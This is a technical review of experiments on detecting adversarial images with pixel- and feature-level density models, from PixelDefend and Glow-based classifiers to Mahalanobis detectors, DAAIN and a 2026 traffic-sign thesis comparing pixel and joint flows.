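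In *PixelDefend*, Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) ran an early test with a PixelCNN, which models images pixel by pixel and, like a flow, gives an exact likelihood. They trained it on clean CIFAR-10 images, using no information about the classifier or the attacks. They then attacked a separate ResNet classifier, changing each pixel value by at most eight brightness steps.

They used FGSM, Carlini-Wagner, DeepFool and a form of PGD. DeepFool repeatedly treats the classifier as linear and steps towards the nearest decision boundary. As a control, they shifted each pixel value by a random whole number from −8 to 8.

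To turn likelihoods into a test, they compared each new image with the N training images. If T training images have a likelihood no higher than the new image's, the p-value is

p = (T + 1)/(N + 1)

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so an image whose likelihood equals or exceeds that of only 499 of them gets a p-value of 0.01. This is a permutation test. If the new image came from the same source as the training images, its likelihood would be equally probable to take any rank among theirs. The p-values of clean test images were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, so the PixelCNN had not simply memorised its training set.

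Detection worked best for random noise, FGSM and PGD. DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner attacks make smaller changes and were harder to detect, though the p-values of their images were also clearly not uniform.

Only 175 of 10,000 clean test images needed more than 4.5 bits per dimension, compared with 9,874 of the copies with random noise added. No density model could have given the noisy copies normal likelihoods on average. The noise takes whole-number values from −8 to 8, so it alone carries log₂ 17 = 4.09 bits per pixel value (ignoring values cut off at 0 or 255). Any model therefore needs at least 4.09 bits per dimension on average to describe the noisy copies, while the clean images averaged 3.0.

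This lower limit does not apply to FGSM or PGD, because anyone who knows the image, the classifier and the attack's settings can compute the perturbation. But the PixelCNN has no access to the classifier, and the perturbation lowered its likelihoods much as random noise did. The experiment therefore tests a case that Kim and Yoon's proofs do not cover.

The control also shows that the test responds more to noise than to whether an image fools the classifier. Random noise lowered the classifier's accuracy only from 92.0% to 87.3%, yet a threshold of 4.5 bits would reject nearly every noisy image. The same threshold could reject a grainy but harmless photograph.

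### Perturbations that raise the likelihood

Song and colleagues note that the PixelCNN detects perturbations that lower an image's likelihood more easily than ones that raise it. Their method for repairing attacked images raises the likelihood by replacing each pixel value with the most probable value within 16 brightness steps. After this repair, the p-values barely separated DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner images from clean ones.

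After repair, the ResNet correctly classified 80% of the DeepFool images and 78% of the Carlini-Wagner images, compared with 85% of clean images put through the same procedure. The likelihood did little to identify the adversarial images that the ResNet still misclassified.

Song and colleagues expected few images to fool both networks because they had trained the classifier and the PixelCNN separately, so the directions that cause a wrong label should have little to do with the directions that raise the likelihood. But an attacker can still pursue both goals when the directions are unrelated. If they are perpendicular, a step halfway between them has 71% (cos 45°) of the full effect on each network, as long as both respond roughly linearly. The goals would conflict only if the directions were opposed. Song and colleagues tried to attack the repair procedure, but the gradients vanished and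 the attack left the images unchanged. That attempt did not test the p-value detector.

### Small perturbations and two ways of finding them

Fetaya and colleagues tested much smaller changes, using a Glow model as both classifier and detector. The model has one Gaussian per class over the flow output z. It predicts the class with the highest likelihood and flags an image if the overall likelihood is too low.

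The model classified only 56.8% of CIFAR-10 images correctly when trained by likelihood alone. A "reweighted" version that adds a classification loss reached 83.2%, and a "split" version that reserves a small part of z for the class reached 84.0%.

The table gives the percentage of attacks that fooled the classifier and went undetected, followed in brackets by the percentage that fooled it, detected or not. The L2 budgets are 0.13 on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 on MNIST.

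| Dataset and attack | Classifier targeted, reweighted | Classifier targeted, split | Both targeted, reweighted | Both targeted, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Carlini-Wagner | 0 (97) | 0 (0) | 6 (99) | 3 (100) |
| CIFAR-10, boundary | 67 (100) | 72 (100) | 100 (100) | 100 (100) |
| MNIST, Carlini-Wagner | 0 (100) | 1 (100) | 17 (100) | 14 (100) |
| MNIST, boundary | 43 (82) | 36 (80) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |

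On CIFAR-10, the Carlini-Wagner attack that targeted only the classifier never succeeded undetected, while the boundary attack did so in 67% to 72% of cases. For the split model, the Carlini-Wagner result doesn't measure detection, because the attack never fooled the classifier. The detector-aware version fooled the same classifier every time, so the classifier-only attack probably failed because its search was unsuccessful rather than because the model was robust.

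The strict threshold on CIFAR-10 accepted only 78.6% of clean test images, wrongly flagging about one in five. Even so, the boundary attack's images passed almost as often as clean ones, so the detector was only slightly better than guessing against this attack.

The detector's reliability on the Carlini-Wagner images is surprising. A clean image averages about 3.53 bits per dimension and the threshold is 4.0, so an average image's log-likelihood has to fall by about 1,000 nats before the detector flags it. In the earlier Gaussian example, a perturbation of this size lowered the log-likelihood by about 3 nats. To lower it by 1,000, the perturbation would have to lie along directions in which natural images vary by only about 0.003, less than one brightness step.

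One likely reason is that the classifier and the density model are the same network. The Carlini-Wagner attack follows the gradient of the class scores, which here are themselves likelihoods, so it may easily move the image in directions where the density changes steeply. The boundary attack uses no gradients, so it lacks this tendency. If this is right, a pixel flow used to protect a separate classifier is unlikely to detect Carlini-Wagner as well. Song and colleagues used a separate classifier, and Carlini-Wagner was among the attacks they found harder to detect.

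### Why the boundary attack passes on CIFAR-10

Fetaya and colleagues changed both attacks to attack the detector as well. They added a penalty to the Carlini-Wagner attack that applies whenever the likelihood falls below the threshold. For the boundary attack, they treated rejected images as an extra class, "non-image", and made the attack aim for one real class. The detector would reject the usual random starting image, so the attack starts from a real image of the target class and moves towards the original.

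This attack succeeded every time on CIFAR-10 and never on MNIST. To find out why, Fetaya and colleagues blended pairs of real images from different classes, x = α·x₁ + (1 − α)·x₀, and scored the blends for values of α between 0 and 1. On MNIST, the likelihood fell sharply between the two digits, and the detector accepted every blend for only 0.5% of the 1,487 pairs. On CIFAR-10, it accepted every blend for all 1,179 pairs, and the blends had a slightly higher average likelihood than the real images. An attacker can therefore move from one CIFAR-10 class to another without crossing a region of low likelihood.

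A single Gaussian behaves the same way. The average of two independent draws from a standard Gaussian has half the squared length of a typical draw, so in 3,072 dimensions the average's log-density is 768 nats higher. When each class forms a separate cluster, the midpoint between images from two classes falls in a low-density gap, as it does in the MNIST model but not in the CIFAR-10 model.

Fetaya and colleagues attribute the difference to image detail unrelated to the class. Most pixels in an MNIST image are easy to predict once we know it shows a 7, but knowing that a photograph shows a cat doesn't tell us its pose or background. To test this explanation, they replaced the black backgrounds of MNIST digits with greyscale CIFAR-10 images. The model still classified 98% of the digits correctly, but its likelihoods for blended images now followed the same pattern as on CIFAR-10.

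The zeros for MNIST overstate the detector's robustness. When the boundary attack targeted only the classifier, it produced undetected adversarial digits in 36% to 43% of cases. Such images therefore exist within the budget, but the detector-aware attack could not reach them without passing through rejected images. An attack that can cross regions of rejected images to reach accepted ones would do better.

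Low likelihoods for blended images do not make a classifier robust either. Zimmermann, Schott and colleagues (2021), in *Score-Based Generative Classifiers*, trained a class-conditional diffusion model on CIFAR-10 pixels. It reached 95.0% accuracy and 3.11 bits per dimension, both better than Fetaya and colleagues' Glow. Across 500 pairs, it also gave blended images lower likelihoods than real ones. PGD still reduced its accuracy to 0% on the 216 images tested, with either an L∞ budget of 8/255 or an L2 budget of 0.5.

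Zimmermann and colleagues did not measure whether the attacked images had low overall likelihoods, so their model might have detected some of them. Their experiment rules out the blending problem as the cause of the wrong labels, but it does not show whether a model with proper gaps between classes would stop the boundary attack from evading detection on photographs.

### The size of the change in later tests

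Mackowiak, Köthe and colleagues (2020), in *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification*, moved to ImageNet photographs of 224×224 pixels. Their flows also act as both classifier and detector, and a setting trades classification accuracy against the quality of the density estimate. The detector uses a two-sided test, flagging images whose likelihood is unusually high or low.

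Carlini-Wagner attacks needed changes roughly twice as large to fool the flow as to fool an ordinary ResNet-50. Attacks that demanded more confidence in the wrong class needed even larger changes, and the detector caught them more easily. When the attack also targeted the detector, detection got worse but still worked reasonably well in some settings, and the attack again needed larger changes.

This fits the earlier argument that attacks which stop at the decision boundary leave a pixel flow little to detect.

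Collaert, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *FlowPure*, found the same dependence on perturbation size with a continuous flow on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 pixels. They trained the flow to move attacked images back to their clean originals. Their detection score is the squared length of the velocity at the start of this path, which assumes that an attacked image has to move further than a clean one. The score detected PGD attacks almost perfectly, even at low perturbation budgets. Scores for Carlini-Wagner images overlapped more with those for clean images, which Collaert and colleagues attribute to the attack's smaller perturbations.

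The score is not a likelihood, and the flow learned from attacked images, unlike a detector trained only on clean data. Despite this advantage, a flow trained on Carlini-Wagner images had difficulty separating them from clean ones. A rival detector, BEYOND, was generally better at this. It makes altered copies of an image and checks whether the copies get the same label and similar encoder features. All of these detection tests used attacks that did not take the detector into account.

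Diffusion models provide another score, the length of the gradient of the log-density with respect to the pixels. *PixelDefend*'s successors use it to decide how much noise to add before repairing an image. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) reports that this length, measured at a single noise level, does not completely separate natural from adversarial images because it depends too much on the level. The evidence is indirect, since the experiment measured accuracy after repair and not detection. Gasimov's traffic-sign experiments are among the few recent tests of a plain pixel likelihood against attacks.

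### InFlow and its batch test

Kumar, Hanfeld and colleagues (2021), in *InFlow*, propose a pixel flow with an "attention mechanism" to detect both OOD images and attacks. The mechanism is a switch c that multiplies the scale and shift in every coupling layer:

y₂ = x₂ ⊙ exp(c·s(x₁)) + c·t(x₁)

This is the usual coupling layer when c = 1. When c = 0, the layer leaves its input unchanged and the volume term is zero, so the image's score is the density of its raw pixel values under a standard Gaussian. The design relies on this score being lower than those of clean images, which get a positive volume term.

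Most of the detection happens in the switch, c, which does not use the flow. A statistical test sets c by comparing 50 new images with 250 clean ones, after an encoder has reduced each image to 32 features. The test measures the distance between the two groups. If randomly reshuffled groups are usually closer together than the original two, all 50 new images get c = 0.

*InFlow* is therefore not evidence for pixel likelihoods. The test also needs a whole batch of suspicious images. One adversarial image among 49 clean ones moves the batch average only a fiftieth as far as 50 adversarial ones would, so the test may well miss it.

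With CIFAR-10 as clean data, *InFlow* reached an AUROC of 100% on SVHN but only 55.6% on small ImageNet pictures. Kumar and colleagues tested attacks only on agents that play Atari games, where the attacker alters the screen image to make the agent choose a bad move. The attack budgets ran from 0.0008 to 0.005, and the largest was about one and a quarter brightness steps. AUROCs were 97.3% to 99.8% for Breakout, 88.0% to 98.1% for Enduro and 59.8% to 65.4% for RoadRunner. Kumar and colleagues suspect that RoadRunner's more detailed pictures hide the changes better.

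Some of the high values may come from the choice of test images, which included only frames on which the attack worked. At the smallest budget, that left 3,626 of 10,000 frames for Breakout. A batch test could respond to the unusual mix of game situations instead of the perturbation. This cannot be the whole explanation, because at a budget of 0.005 the test images included every frame and the AUROC was still 97.3% for Breakout and 93.9% for Enduro.

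### Which changes a pixel density detects

Tests on ordinary image damage show in more detail what pixel likelihoods respond to. The table gives AUROCs, in per cent, for a pure pixel flow that Mackowiak and colleagues trained on ImageNet and for *InFlow* on CIFAR-10 at the mildest level of damage. The datasets and damage levels differ, so only the broad pattern can be compared.

| Type of damage | Pixel flow, two-sided test | *InFlow*, mildest level |
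|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 94.9 | 22.9 |
| Defocus blur | 95.7 | 54.1 |
| Lower contrast | 96.7 | 100 |
| Fog | 94.8 | 100 |
| JPEG compression | 66.2 | 48.5 |
| Brightness | 44.7 | 100 |
| Frost | 43.1 | 100 |
| Snow | 38.1 | 100 |

The pixel flow detects noise well but misses changes in brightness, while *InFlow* does the reverse, as one would expect if its detection depends mostly on its encoder features.

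The pixel flow's results fit the way coupling layers predict pixels from their neighbours. Noise makes the neighbours less informative and lowers the likelihood. Blur, fog and low contrast make them more informative, so they probably raise the likelihood. The flow detects them only because its test also has an upper threshold, and Song and colleagues' one-sided test would probably miss them. A change in brightness shifts neighbouring pixels together and leaves their relationship almost unchanged.

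The same reasoning explains most of the results on attacks. FGSM and PGD with a budget of eight brightness steps disturb the relationship between neighbouring pixels across the whole image, and a pixel density model detects them. DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner disturb it less, so they are harder to detect unless the attack happens to follow directions in which the density changes steeply. The boundary attack on CIFAR-10 finds small changes that hardly affect the likelihood.

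A large change can also have little effect on the log-density if it is smooth. If the average brightness of natural images has a standard deviation of 0.1, making every pixel brighter by 8/255 lowers the log-density under a Gaussian model by 0.031²/(2 × 0.1²), or about 0.05 nats. The dense noise in the earlier example, with the same budget, lowered it by 197 nats. A uniform change in brightness would rarely fool a classifier, but an attacker could search among smooth patterns of light and shade for one that does. None of the attacks in these experiments searched only among such patterns, so the good results against PGD are little evidence of how well density models would detect them.

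## Adversarial images scored by density models of features

A density model of features can detect an attack only if the attack produces features that are rare among clean images. Test results vary on how often this happens, partly because researchers train their detectors differently. Many of the best published results come from detectors trained on attacked images as well as clean ones.

### Kernel density on the last hidden layer

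Researchers tried simpler density models on features before they tried flows. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, used kernel density estimation, which places a Gaussian bump on every training example and adds up the bumps. If the classifier assigns an image to class t and h is the image's feature vector at the last hidden layer, the score is

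K(h) = Σᵢ exp(−‖h − hᵢ‖²/σ²)

where the sum runs over the features hᵢ of the training images of class t. The score therefore depends on the predicted class. If the width σ is too small, the density has gaps between the training examples, and if it is too large, the shape of the class disappears.

Feinman and colleagues tracked the scores of a few MNIST digits during an attack with the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats FGSM in small steps. Density fell under the original class and rose under the wrong class, and the two usually crossed near the step where the label changed. The mimicry objection predicts this movement, although Feinman and colleagues expected attacks to approach the wrong class without reaching it.

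They then measured how often an attack lowers an image's density. One version of BIM stopped as soon as the label changed, and another continued well beyond that point. JSMA changes a few pixels strongly, and the version of the Carlini-Wagner attack in this test also limits the number of changed pixels. The table gives the percentage of attacked images with a lower density than their originals.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Average L2 change on CIFAR-10 |
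|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 95.6 | 70.1 | 2.74 |
| BIM, stopped early | 98.0 | 76.4 | 0.48 |
| BIM, continued | 90.5 | 98.8 | 2.14 |
| JSMA | 98.5 | 91.5 | 3.45 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 98.4 | 92.4 | 2.70 |

Continuing the attack lowered the density more often on CIFAR-10 and less often on MNIST. The CIFAR-10 features may have moved past the wrong class, while more of the MNIST features may have settled inside it.

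Feinman and colleagues also compared the attacked CIFAR-10 images with copies that had the same amount of random noise. The attacked image had the lower density in 70% to 99% of cases, depending on the attack. This is an advantage of modelling features, because Song and colleagues' pixel likelihoods fell for harmless noise much as they did for attacks.

### Opposite results for the Carlini-Wagner attack

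Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, retested kernel density with the L2 version of their attack, aiming each image at a chosen wrong class. The detector worked on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10, 80% of the adversarial images had a higher density than their originals. Carlini and Wagner concluded that the method cannot work on that dataset.

The two experiments used different classifiers. Feinman and colleagues' network was 82.6% accurate on CIFAR-10, and Carlini and Wagner's ResNet was 91.5% accurate. The attacks also changed the images by different amounts. In another of Carlini and Wagner's tests, the L2 attack fooled an unprotected CIFAR-10 ResNet with an average change of 0.169, about a sixteenth of the 2.70 in Feinman and colleagues' experiment.

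A small attack should end near the decision boundary, where the earlier one-dimensional example had a gap of low density. In many dimensions, the density can rise there instead. Suppose the features of a class spread around their centre with standard deviation s in each of d directions. A vector at distance r from that centre has an average squared distance of r² + d·s² to the class's training vectors. For a typical clean vector, r² is about d·s². If an attacked vector lies nearer to the wrong class's centre than clean vectors usually lie to their own, it is therefore also closer on average to that class's training vectors, and probably has a higher kernel density. With d = 512 and s = 1, this holds for any attacked vector within 22.6 of the wrong class's centre. Carlini and Wagner did not test this explanation.

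Both percentages come from comparing each attacked image with its own original, so neither is a detection rate. A detector has to compare an attacked image with clean images in general. An attack that lowered every image's density very slightly would score 100% in Feinman and colleagues' table but almost always escape detection.

### The Mahalanobis detector

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the kernel bumps with one Gaussian per class and a covariance matrix Σ shared by all classes. They justify this choice by comparing the Gaussian model with a classifier's last layer. The log-density of h under class c, with mean μ_c, is

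log p(h | c) = −½·hᵀΣ⁻¹h + μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹h − ½·μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c + constant

The first term is the same for every class, so it cancels when we turn the densities into class probabilities. The remaining terms are linear in h, like the scores that a classifier's last layer computes. Lee and colleagues infer that the features of a trained classifier may be roughly Gaussian within each class. They support this by showing that assigning each image to the class whose mean is nearest in Mahalanobis distance is about as accurate as using the classifier itself.

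This accuracy depends only on the linear terms, so it is weak evidence that the density is right. The first term doesn't affect the predicted class but strongly affects the density. It covers all directions in feature space, including those that the class scores ignore, so the detector can catch attacks that disturb features in those directions.

The full detector uses logistic regression to combine scores from several layers, a design later reused for the residual flow. Lee and colleagues fitted the weights to 10% of the test images and their attacked versions, once with the same attack as in the test and once with FGSM only. The table gives AUROCs in per cent for ResNet and for DenseNet, another convolutional classifier.

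| Classifier and data | DeepFool, tuned on DeepFool | DeepFool, tuned on FGSM | Carlini-Wagner, tuned on Carlini-Wagner | Carlini-Wagner, tuned on FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 83.41 | 83.42 | 87.31 | 87.95 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 77.57 | 75.63 | 87.05 | 86.20 |
| DenseNet, SVHN | 95.10 | 93.47 | 97.03 | 96.95 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 91.57 | 78.06 | 95.84 | 93.90 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 85.26 | 81.95 | 91.77 | 90.96 |
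| ResNet, SVHN | 95.73 | 72.20 | 92.15 | 86.73 |

FGSM and BIM were easy to detect, with AUROCs above 95% under either kind of tuning. For DenseNet, the choice of attack used for tuning hardly affected the results. For ResNet, tuning on FGSM lowered the AUROC on DeepFool by up to 23.5 points. Both kinds of tuning use attacked images, so the table does not show how well the Gaussians would detect attacks if tuned on clean data alone.

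Replacing the Mahalanobis detector's Gaussians with a residual flow did not improve detection in one of the few tests of the residual flow on attacked images. In *AdvFlow*, Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2020) trained both detectors partly on attacked images and tested them on an attack that only queries the classifier. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 97.90% for the flow and 97.95% for the Mahalanobis detector. On SVHN, it was 69.70% for the flow and 73.17% for the Mahalanobis detector.

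### How deep in the network an attack shows

Lee and colleagues found that early layers of a DenseNet often gave better scores than the last one, including for DeepFool images. Wójcik, Morawiecki and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Examples Detection and Analysis with Layer-wise Autoencoders*, found nearly the opposite. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a compact code and then rebuilds the input from it, on clean activations at the end of each block. For each image, they recorded the reconstruction error, which measures how far the activations are from the normal range, and the length of the code, which measures where the activations lie within that range.

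FGSM images already stood out after the first block. DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner and PGD images stayed within the normal range for several blocks and stood out mainly in the last ones. Wójcik and colleagues argue that a small change in the image can grow as it passes through the layers. If each of 30 layers could enlarge a difference by up to 20%, the difference could grow by a factor of up to 1.2³⁰, or about 240. Differences between clean images can grow too, so the attack stands out only if the network enlarges changes in the attack's direction more than changes in the directions in which clean images ordinarily vary.

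The results for early layers may conflict because density models and autoencoders measure abnormality differently. In the earlier example of a shift of 0.01 along a direction with a standard deviation of 0.001, the log-density falls by 50 nats, but the squared reconstruction error rises by at most 0.0001. An early layer could therefore contain evidence that a Gaussian or a flow detects but an autoencoder misses.

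The reconstruction error also detected adversarial images better than the length of the code did. For a ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a detector trained only on clean data, the reconstruction error reached an AUROC of 83.2% on DeepFool and 78.5% on Carlini-Wagner. The length of the code reached 46.2% and 49.8%, no better than guessing. This supports the earlier warning against projecting features onto fewer directions before fitting a flow.

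Running PGD for more steps made it easier to detect, consistent with the overshooting that Feinman and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results suggest.

### Density alone or a classifier trained on attacks

A detector that uses density alone needs only clean images to set its threshold. Many detectors instead feed densities to a second classifier, which learns how to weigh those densities from attacked images. Aldahdooh and colleagues call a detector supervised if its training includes attacked images and unsupervised if it includes only clean ones.

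Feinman and colleagues' headline AUROC of 85.5% on CIFAR-10 comes from a supervised detector. The detector uses logistic regression to combine the kernel density with an uncertainty score, which measures how much the network's predictions vary when random units are switched off. Its training data included examples of every attack in the test.

Wójcik and colleagues tested both approaches on the reconstruction error and code length from each block. Their unsupervised detector is an isolation forest, a general method for finding outliers. The table gives AUROCs in per cent on CIFAR-10.

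| Attack | DenseNet, clean data only | DenseNet, trained on the attack | ResNet, clean data only | ResNet, trained on the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 78.38 | 99.03 | 97.24 | 100.00 |
| BIM | 97.51 | 99.96 | 94.93 | 99.91 |
| PGD | 94.20 | 99.38 | 77.25 | 94.03 |
| DeepFool | 65.31 | 88.26 | 78.19 | 91.37 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 68.15 | 94.34 | 74.29 | 93.95 |

Training the detector on attack examples raised its AUROC for Carlini-Wagner by 26 points on DenseNet and by 20 on ResNet. The inputs therefore contained evidence that a general outlier test did not use, and the high AUROCs of supervised detectors are a poor guide to how a flow trained only on clean features would perform.

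A supervised detector may not work on attacks it wasn't trained on. Using DenseNet and CIFAR-10, Lee and colleagues also tested a logistic regression that took kernel density and the classifier's confidence as inputs. Its AUROC for detecting BIM was 96.8% when it was trained on BIM, but 3.1% when it was trained on FGSM, which means it almost always ranked BIM images as less likely to be adversarial than non-adversarial images.

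Feinman and colleagues' measurements on CIFAR-10 suggest why. FGSM made the network's predictions more uncertain for 74.7% of images, while the continued version of BIM did so for only 4.0%. A detector that learns from FGSM to treat low confidence as a sign of attack will score confident BIM images as especially normal. Both attacks lowered the kernel density in most cases, so a threshold on density alone would probably have avoided this reversal.

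On SVHN, Wójcik and colleagues' supervised detector for a ResNet did worse than their isolation forest on two attacks that neither was trained on. The supervised detector, trained only on FGSM images, reached 75.7% on DeepFool and 87.0% on Carlini-Wagner. The isolation forest, trained only on clean images, reached 89.4% and 90.0%. The comparison is not exact, because the supervised detector used the full codes, while the isolation forest used two numbers per block.

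Training a detector on examples of the attack it will face may not be enough to make it reliable. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner retested a detector network that takes a ResNet's intermediate activations as input. It caught 99% of FGSM and JSMA images. Against Carlini-Wagner images, the best version they could train caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of clean images.

Lee et al. and Wójcik et al. exclude clean images that the classifier mislabels, which probably makes their detectors look better than they would in use. Such images are more likely to have unusual features and so cause false alarms.

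### A flow on a segmentation network's activations

Density alone did badly when von Baußnern, Otterbach and colleagues (2021), in *DAAIN*, fitted flows to the activations of a segmentation network, which assigns a class to every pixel. They used ESPNet, a network trained on Cityscapes street scenes, and reduced the images to 512×256 pixels. The detector works as follows:

1. Record the activations of all layers, enlarge each layer's map to the size of the image, and stack the maps into a block.
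2. Pick random points in the block that keep a minimum distance from each other, a pattern known as blue noise. Use the same points for every image. Depending on the minimum distance, this gives 262 or 1,784 activations.
3. Train a flow with affine coupling layers on these activations from clean images.
4. Compute a score for each new image from the flow output z.

Keeping the points secret is also meant to make it harder for an attacker to target the detector.

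The flow modelling 1,784 activations did not give lower log-likelihoods to attacked images, or to unusual ones such as foggy scenes. Von Baußnern and colleagues wrote that this made "detection by simple density estimation impossible". Each kind of attack or damage produced its own pattern of activations that were high together, but the flow's density did not reflect these patterns.

They therefore used the flow only to compute z and tried several other scores. The table gives the results for each score, averaged over four attacks and four kinds of ordinary damage, using the best flow configuration for that score. FPR95 is the share of clean images wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of the attacked or damaged images.

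| Score computed on z | AUROC (%) | FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Histograms | 72.3 | 61.5 |
| Distance from the origin | 67.3 | 68.0 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 56.7 | 86.9 |
| Harmonic mean | 54.8 | 93.4 |

In a separate ranking of configurations, the best average is slightly higher, with an AUROC of 75.3% and an FPR95 of 58%. Von Baußnern and colleagues concede that so many false alarms might rule out practical use. The distance from the origin ranks images the same way log p(z) does, so part of the density carried some information.

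The histogram score uses clean images to estimate how common an image's value is in each coordinate of z, and adds up the negative logarithms of these frequencies. If clean images gave a standard Gaussian z, this sum would rank images almost exactly as distance from the origin does. The five-point difference between the two scores suggests the flow fitted the clean activations poorly.

A poor fit would not be surprising, because the training set has only 2,975 images, fewer than two for each of the 1,784 dimensions. *SAFe* also fits flows to features of Cityscapes images, but it treats every position as a separate sample and so gets thousands of samples from each image. DAAIN's failure is therefore stronger evidence against its way of sampling activations than against feature flows in general.

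The next table gives AUROCs in per cent for each attack or kind of damage, with two baselines. The softmax baseline uses the network's highest confidence anywhere in the image. The dropout baseline switches off random units in ten separate runs and measures how much the confidence varies.

| Attack or damage | DAAIN | Dropout | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step, aimed at "road" | 84.8 | 50.1 | 22.4 |
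| FGSM, five steps, no target | 57.4 | 49.7 | 53.2 |
| FGSM, five steps, aimed at "person" | 51.7 | 49.5 | 49.1 |
| Universal perturbation made on another network | 56.8 | 48.9 | 32.7 |
| Fog | 100.0 | 77.7 | 42.4 |
| Image turned upside down | 100.0 | 55.6 | 18.2 |
| Frost | 85.0 | 59.8 | 0.0 |
| Changed colours | 66.7 | 41.8 | 50.0 |

DAAIN beats both baselines in every row, but its AUROC averages 87.9% on ordinary damage and only 62.7% on attacks. The five-step untargeted attack was much harder to detect than the one-step attack, although their per-pixel success rates were similar (73% and 75%), so weak attacks do not explain the difference. The one-step attack had twice the perturbation budget, 0.02 instead of 0.01.

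The baselines are also easy to beat, and von Baußnern and colleagues note that they were not designed for this task. The highest confidence among 131,072 pixels is weak evidence about the image as a whole. For frost, reversing the softmax baseline's score would give perfect detection.

The flow was trained only on clean images, but the best score and configuration were chosen using results on attacked and damaged images. A designer with no examples of attacks could not choose them this way.

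### Recent tests with large encoders

Few newer studies test density models of features on adversarial images. Flows on features have been used for other purposes. *Safeguarding AI in Medical Imaging* (2025) fits a RealNVP to ResNet-18 features to find unusual medical images, and *CLIP-Flow* aims to detect AI-generated pictures. No published work appears to test a flow on CLIP or DINOv2 features against adversarial images. The experiments with diffusion likelihoods described earlier used natural shifts rather than adversarial images.

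Other recent detectors for CLIP do not estimate a density. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) edits one layer of CLIP so that its response along a chosen direction is near zero for clean images and large for attacked ones. *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) fine-tunes CLIP to recognise adversarial pictures of faces.

The closest evidence comes from simple density and distance scores. In *GeoDetect*, Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested these scores on the output of CLIP's image encoder, using attacks that could change each pixel by up to 8/255. With a ResNet-50 version of CLIP, kernel density reached an AUROC of at least 98.7% on each of five image datasets, and Mahalanobis distance reached at least 96.6%.

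These attacks targeted the encoder's output rather than a decision between a few classes. The theory behind *GeoDetect* also assumes an attacker who moves the features as far from the clean distribution as possible. Such an attacker does the opposite of mimicking clean features, which makes the attack easy to detect by density.

Tests on ALBEF show that detection can depend on which part of the model is attacked. ALBEF encodes an image and a text separately, then fuses the two in a third network. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues attacked either the image encoder's output or the fused output, but computed the density and distance scores only from the image encoder's output. On ImageNet, attacking the fused output instead of the image encoder's output lowered the AUROC from 96.8% to 66.8% for kernel density, from 99.9% to 81.4% for the Mahalanobis distance, and from 98.6% to 51.9% for the distance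 to the nearest clean images. On CIFAR-10, all three stayed above 99%. An attack can therefore change a system's final output while leaving the features the detector models close to normal, but whether it does depends on the images.

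## A direct comparison on traffic signs

Gasimov's bachelor thesis at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, dated March 2026, compares a flow on pixels alone with one that also uses a classifier's features, testing both on the same attacks. It concludes that adding features makes detection worse throughout. But in the thesis's own tables, the flow with added features has the higher AUROC in 39 of 72 comparisons.

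### The two flows

Both designs are Glow flows trained only on clean images, and both monitor a classifier whose weights stay frozen. The pixel flow takes the three colour channels of the image. The joint flow takes the same three channels together with a feature map from the classifier:

1. Record the activations of one layer while the classifier processes the image.
2. Enlarge this map to the size of the image by bilinear interpolation, which computes each new value as a weighted average of the four nearest old ones.
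3. Rescale each channel to mean zero and variance one, using statistics from the clean training images.
4. Stack the result on the colour channels and fit the flow to the whole stack.

The joint flow therefore estimates log p(x, h), the log-density of an image x together with its features h. No flow in the thesis estimates log p(h) alone.

Gasimov used four sets of traffic signs: LISA (American), GTSRB (German), DFG (Slovenian, in high resolution) and Synset (computer-generated). The six classifiers were ResNet18, DenseNet121, MobileNetV2, ShuffleNetV2, EfficientNet B0 and CNN-STN, a convolutional network that straightens the picture before classifying it. The attacks were FGSM, PGD with ten steps and APGD. None of them took the detector into account, and each had an L∞ budget of 0.1. The main comparison used features from each classifier's first convolutional layer, which had given better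 detection than deeper layers.

### What the tables show

The table gives the number of comparisons in which the joint flow has the higher AUROC, and each flow's average over its 18 AUROCs, in per cent.

| Dataset | Joint flow higher | Pixel flow, average | Joint flow, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| LISA | 15 of 18 | 97.3 | 97.7 |
| GTSRB | 0 of 18 | 99.4 | 98.0 |
| DFG | 15 of 18 | 90.3 | 95.1 |
| Synset | 9 of 18 | 97.4 | 98.4 |

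Features helped most on DFG, where the pixel flow was weakest. On GTSRB the pixel flow never fell below 97.4%, so there was little left to gain. Some individual results differ widely:

| Dataset, classifier and attack | Pixel flow | Joint flow |
|---|---|---|
| DFG, ResNet18, APGD | 80.1 | 97.9 |
| GTSRB, ResNet18, APGD | 98.9 | 98.6 |
| LISA, MobileNetV2, PGD | 92.4 | 99.3 |
| GTSRB, CNN-STN, PGD | 100 | 89.3 |
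| DFG, CNN-STN, PGD | 98.4 | 85.9 |
| Synset, CNN-STN, FGSM | 73.5 | 99.7 |

Even if the column labels were mixed up, the results would not support the conclusion. With the labels swapped, the pixel flow would win 39 comparisons and lose 33, including all 18 on GTSRB. Gasimov also writes that the pixel flow routinely exceeds 98% against APGD, but the column labelled as the pixel flow does so in 6 of 24 cases and the other column in 7.

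When the classifier is CNN-STN, the joint flow has the lower AUROC in 11 of 12 comparisons, but with the other five classifiers it has the higher AUROC in 38 of 60. CNN-STN supplied 100 feature channels, more than any other classifier. If its features were taken after the straightening step, they would also no longer line up with the pixels of the original image.

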